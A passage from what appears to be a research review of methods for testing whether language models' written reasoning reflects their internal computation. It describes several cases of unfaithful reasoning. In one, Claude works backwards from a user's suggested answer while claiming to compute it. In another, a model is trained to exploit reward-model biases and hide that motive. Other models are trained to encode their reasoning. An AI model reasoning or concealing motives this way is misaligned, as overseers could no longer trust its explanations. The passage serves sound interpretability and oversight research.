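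These labels are uncertain. When the researchers asked Llama the same problems again without the remark, it solved 59% of them, so many of the switches may have been chance. Only 47 of its 185 problems stayed unsolved in two further attempts. The comparison is also biased towards the result, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model can more easily rebuild deleted steps in problems it had solved unaided, so the deletions should affect those answers less.

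Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) also used constructed cases in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. According to Angdembay and colleagues, they too found that metrics based on altering the reasoning scored below chance. Because the two teams used different labels, it is less likely that the benchmark's annotators caused the whole effect.

Another approach is to train the fault into a model. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, put the correct answer in each prompt and trained a model to write out a full solution anyway. They trained other models to write their reasoning in a code or about an unrelated task, and they report that they could tell the faults apart using their metrics.

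The first model had the answer in its prompt, so they describe its reasoning as post-hoc by design. The model didn't need the reasoning, but it could still read its answer off the last line of the solution. For the healthy comparison, they trained the same model on ordinary solutions, and they acknowledge that nothing establishes whether that model's reasoning is healthy.

Their metric for whether reasoning is necessary compares the answer's probability with the reasoning ($p$) and without it ($q$):

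$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\log p - \log q}{-(\log p + \log q)}$$

If removing the reasoning lowers a model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.90, the formula gives a score of 0.83, but a much larger fall from 0.60 to 0.30 scores only 0.40. The formula therefore gives confident models high scores even when removing the reasoning has little effect. Testing it on a few specially trained models would not reveal this weakness if the models' faults were large enough for the formula to sort them correctly anyway.

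Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model trained to show a fault must keep its general abilities, or it stops being informative about ordinary capable models. Angdembay and colleagues found a related problem when they told models the answer and asked them to justify it. Classifiers trained on the models' activations recognised these justifications in all seven models tested, but the same classifiers did not reliably detect unfaithful reasoning in the two models checked against the human labels. Classifiers trained on the cases with a user's remark did somewhat better, though for Llama only on wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.616.

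### Checking a detector against itself

A simpler way to check a detector doesn't require knowing which reasoning is faithful. The detector should give the same verdict when a text is changed only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as by paraphrasing it. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to six kinds of detector using 14,996 pieces of reasoning. A detector that labeled everything faithful would pass, so *SIFT* also included changes that should reverse the verdict.

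Over 80% of the detectors' inconsistency came from random variation between runs with different seeds, although the researchers had expected the changes in the text to be the main cause. Combining four runs of an existing detector worked almost as well as the new detector they had designed for the purpose. Every existing detector also lost at least 0.15 AUROC when moved to a new subject, model or language, so a good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

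Mohammad and colleagues also prove a limit on detectors that rely only on a model's responses to edits. Such a detector cannot distinguish a model that uses its written reasoning from one whose written reasoning plays no part in its answer if both respond identically to every edit in the test. This is nearly true by definition, and more runs or better labels would not change it. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need edits to which the two models respond differently, or measurements from inside the network.

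## Comparing written reasoning with internal computation

Suppose a model writes that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and then answers "Austin". It may have worked out the state first and then the capital, as the text describes. Or it may have memorised that Austin goes with Dallas, and written the step about Texas because explanations usually include one. If an experimenter changes Dallas to Oakland, either kind of model can answer "Sacramento", though the second would do so by recalling another memorised pair. If the experimenter instead changes the written state to California, both models might follow the text or both might correct it. If they respond alike to every edit, Mohammad and colleagues' limit applies, and the experimenter needs measurements from inside the network to tell them apart.

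Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, add that deleting a step from the text leaves the same information in the weights, so the model may rebuild the step while answering. Researchers have therefore begun to edit the model itself, or at least to measure what happens inside it when they edit the text:

| Method | Input | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter measures |
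|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | One prompt, up to the token to be explained | Groups of internal features | Later features and the next token |
| Unlearning | A question and the model's own reasoning | The weights, to make one step less likely | The answer given without reasoning |
| Shared-feature removal | A question, with and without reasoning | Features active in both runs | The answer's probability |
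| Decay along the chain | A question and a correct chain of steps | One written step, with later steps deleted | Confidence in the answer, and internal activations |

### Tracing the steps behind an answer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to map how a model gets from a prompt to its next token:

1. Train a more readable replacement for part of the network. A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The replacement uses "features" instead. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
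2. Run one prompt through the replacement, with attention fixed as it was in the original model. Add correction terms so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. Draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the next token. A feature with activation $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$.
4. Drop the minor connections and group related features.
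5. Suppress or activate a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the original.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a replacement with 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without any written reasoning. The graph contained both processes described above. One path ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

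They also found a case where the written reasoning misrepresented the calculation. Claude had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand as 4. Claude can't compute that cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8, which leads to 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and from features for dividing by 5, so Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. Checking the figure would not have revealed the problem, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

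For comparison, the researchers asked for the square root of 0.64. The graph for this problem showed the model computing the square root of 64, and the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. In the cosine problem, changing the suggested answer always produced reasoning that ended at the new suggestion. This ordinary prompt edit would have revealed the suggestion's influence without access to the network. The cosine problem's graph adds an account of how the suggestion produced the 0.8. Graphs could be more useful when nobody knows which part of the prompt to edit, but Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find.

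Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to please reward models, which score responses during training, by exploiting biases described in a fictional study. One supposed bias was toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model had also been trained not to disclose this motive when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found features representing the biases, and suppressing these features cut the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The intervention therefore identified a cause that the model's own explanation would have omitted, although Lindsey and colleagues again knew what to look for.

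### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The replacement model also only roughly approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and the two models' top predictions matched only half the time. The correction terms make the outputs match for any single prompt, but nobody can interpret these terms, and the replacement may still use different mechanisms to produce the same outputs.

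Because the attention is fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In the cosine problem, it therefore can't show why the model used the user's answer at all, which is probably what an auditor would most want to know.

Suppressing a feature can affect more than the process under study. One of the Texas features also responds to Texas law and government, so suppressing it removes more than the fact that Dallas is in Texas. A change in the answer is most convincing when it is specific to the features suppressed. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for naming a capital made it output words that weren't capitals.

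### Entity substitution inside the network

The same tools can replace an entity in the model's internal computation without changing the prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the step through Texas affected the original answer, because the prompt still said Dallas and the direct path from Dallas favoured Austin. Some replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activation, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into the computation.

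Just as the model reached Austin by two paths, it could draw on both a passage and its memory for the same answer, which complicates the question of where the answer came from. For the passage about Germany in the First World War, tracing the unedited run could help show which source contributed more. If most of the support for "Germany" came from the word in the passage, the model was using the passage, but if most came from features for the war and the United States, it was probably recalling the fact.

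Claude 3.5 Haiku also has internal signals of familiarity. By default, features that respond to any name activate features that mark the name as unknown, and features for a familiar entity suppress the latter. A similar circuit treats a question as unanswerable unless features for a known answer override this default. These signals may help predict whether a model has a memorised answer it could use. But a model that has memorised a fact may still follow a passage that contradicts it, as Qwen2.5-7B usually did.

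Familiarity signals might also explain part of the accuracy lost on fictitious documents. The name "Velanthor" should leave the unknown-name features active, which could make a model less likely to answer even when the passage contains the information needed. Tighidet and colleagues' results give this explanation little support, since models didn't consistently refuse more often on the fictitious versions. Researchers could test it directly by suppressing the unknown-name features while the model processes the passage about Velanthor and checking whether accuracy recovers.

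### Erasing the knowledge behind a step

Tutek and colleagues test written reasoning by changing the model's weights. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without written reasoning, and keep the question only if the answers agree. They then train the model to be less likely to produce the content words of one sentence in the reasoning, while keeping its output on sentences from other questions close to the original. Finally, they ask the question again without written reasoning. If the answer changes, they count that sentence as faithful, and they count the whole reasoning as faithful if at least one of its sentences is.

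They tested four models with up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. For comparison, they also had another language model insert a mistake into one step of the written reasoning. The table shows how often the answer changed after unlearning and, in brackets, after an inserted mistake:

| Model | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40% (16%) | 44% (18%) | 29% (30%) | 31% (32%) |
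| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% (31%) | 69% (46%) | 65% (65%) | 71% (48%) |
| Mistral-7B | 40% (32%) | 60% (36%) | 45% (37%) | 48% (30%) |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% (28%) | 46% (38%) | 54% (52%) | 22% (50%) |

Tutek and colleagues suggest that text edits may underestimate faithfulness. But their comparison favours unlearning, because they unlearn every step in turn and count the reasoning as faithful if any attempt changes the answer, while the text-editing test alters only one step.

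Repeated attempts also give collateral damage more chances to change the answer. The researchers checked for damage with 20 other questions from the same dataset. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, unlearning one step changed 4.3% of those answers on average. The reasoning had about five steps. If each attempt had an independent 4.3% chance of changing the answer, at least one of the five would change it about 20% of the time ($1 - 0.957^5$), which is a large part of the 31% in the table. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same calculation gives about 15%, far below its 71%. These estimates are rough and may be too high, because some of the other questions may have needed the erased fact.

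Reasoning often ends by stating the answer, and erasing that sentence by training the model to make it less likely can also suppress the answer directly. In one example, removing a step that stated the prediction lowered the prediction's probability. A fairer count of the steps that affect a prediction would leave out those that state it.

After unlearning, the models' new reasoning supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of the cases examined. Tutek and colleagues take this as evidence that the unlearning had a deep effect. But they examined only cases where the answer had also changed when the model reasoned first, so the new reasoning would tend to support the new answer anyway.

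They found that the less likely the erased steps became, the more often answers changed, with a strong correlation of 0.935. They interpret this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful, but acknowledge that stronger training would also do more damage. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of erasing it.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have reached the answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on faithfulness. The test also can't cover questions that a model answers differently when it reasons, where written reasoning clearly affects the answer. A changed answer shows only that the model used the step's content, and that content may still omit a decisive hint, as in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments.

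### Removing features shared with the written reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, leave the weights alone and remove features while the model is answering. They run each question twice, once for a direct answer and once with the model's written reasoning in the prompt. At the point where the model is about to answer, a sparse autoencoder breaks its activations into features. The researchers remove the features active in both runs from the direct run and measure how far the answer's probability falls:

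$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P(\hat y \mid r')$$

Here $\hat y$ is the answer, $r$ is the model's activations at one layer and $r'$ is the same activations without the shared features. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. Like Tutek and colleagues, they use only questions where the direct and reasoned answers agree. The table gives the score averaged over layers:

| Model | LogiQA | OpenBookQA | ARC Easy | GSM8K |
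|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

The shared features made up 33% to 75% of those active in the direct run. Removing an equal number of random unshared features usually had much less effect. For Llama on ARC Easy, however, it lowered the answer's probability by 0.20, about half as much as removing the shared features did. In a separate test, the shared features alone restored the answer's original probability, while random sets of the same size restored less than half of it on average.

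These are good controls for whether the shared features matter to the answer, but weaker evidence about the written reasoning. Suppose a model settles on option B immediately and then writes an argument for it. The features that produced B in the direct run would probably be active again after the argument. Post-hoc reasoning may well get a high score, then, although Wang and colleagues interpret scores near zero as a possible sign of it.

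The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that the effect came from features that merely represent the answer. To find these features, they gave the model each option letter by itself and recorded which features became active. Leaving those features in place hardly changed the effect. But a feature that responds to reading "B" may differ from one that makes the model say "B", so this control could miss the second kind.

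The score also depends on the model's confidence, because a probability of 0.3 can't fall by more than 0.3. This may be why every model scored highest on ARC Easy, the easiest of the multiple-choice sets. The score varies by layer too. Llama's score on LogiQA was 0.35 at its highest-scoring layer, more than twice its average across layers, and Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either figure.

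To see what the shared features represented, the researchers matched them with automatically written descriptions. For a question about Chinese folk art, some features corresponded to topics in the written reasoning, but another represented Chinese-to-English translation, which the reasoning never mentioned. Across their examples, some features that mattered to the answer didn't appear in the text, and the strongest features didn't cover everything in the text.

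### How the influence of steps changes along a chain

In February 2026, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured whether later steps matter less than earlier ones. They corrupt one step in a correct chain, delete everything after it, and measure the model's confidence in the right answer. Confidence here is the margin $LD$ between the scores (logits) of the right answer's token and its strongest rival, scaled to allow comparison between models. The loss is

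$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A negative score means the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer.

Ye and colleagues tested three models on 100 problems each from GSM8K, ProntoQA and Dyck-n, a bracket-matching task. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored about 96 and Gemma-2-9B scored 61.5. On ProntoQA, DeepSeek scored 84.3, Llama 20.6 and Gemma −52.5, even though all three were at least 99% accurate. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning on ProntoQA is post-hoc and interferes with an answer it has already computed. Gemma's result may have a simpler explanation. A typical corruption changes "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus", and the negation itself could make "False" more likely on problems where that is the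 right answer.

The paper calls the step with the largest average effect the "reasoning horizon" and reports that it falls 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. But in its results, the horizon ranges from step 5 of 8 (63%) to the last step, and it falls within the reported range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task. For Llama and DeepSeek on ProntoQA, the last step had the largest effect, so there were no later steps in which the effect could decay.

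Deleting the later steps also makes the scores hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect may mean only that the steps before the corrupted one were enough. A large effect may come partly from losing the later steps, so this test should include the same control as the Huhulian example, a chain that stops after the correct step.

Ye and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the models' activations. On the bracket task, a probe recovered the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, but Gemma solved none of the problems. They conclude that the model had the relevant information and didn't use it. The probe's success is less surprising than it sounds, because each written step states the number of open brackets and the probe reads the activations at the end of that step. The number also doesn't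 determine which type of bracket comes next, which is what the model has to answer.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, tools that read activations were no better than the transcript for predicting the effects of edits. Even a probe for the right information would show only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, an experimenter has to change it inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

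### Longer reasoning and larger models

A traced graph explains only one token, but written reasoning can contain thousands. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore trace only a few tokens per sentence, choosing those where the model was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed the sentence or what followed. They then compare the traced circuits with a representation of the written sentences and treat a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

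The detector reportedly outperformed earlier ones on all four parts of FaithCoT-Bench. But agreeing with the benchmark's human labels doesn't establish that it found a real mismatch between the written reasoning and the model's computation. The detector also represents the written sentences using the model's own activations, so it compares two internal measurements, and neither is necessarily what a person would understand from the text.

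Interpreting the graphs also takes time. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model, instead of a person, group the features. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, like the one about Dallas. Those prompts have a known intermediate step, which is easier to find than an unexpected one.

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open library for this kind of analysis, was tested by its developers on models with up to 14 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the main exception, traced by researchers at Anthropic, which had access to its activations.

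The methods also agree only weakly with one another. For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, Wang and colleagues found that their score had a rank correlation of about 0.10 with the tests that edit text, 0.25 with unlearning and 0.30 with Shen, Tan and colleagues' detector. They expected low correlations because the tests measure different properties. If so, reasoning that does well on one test could still fail another, and the comparison can't show which score, if any, tracks faithfulness.
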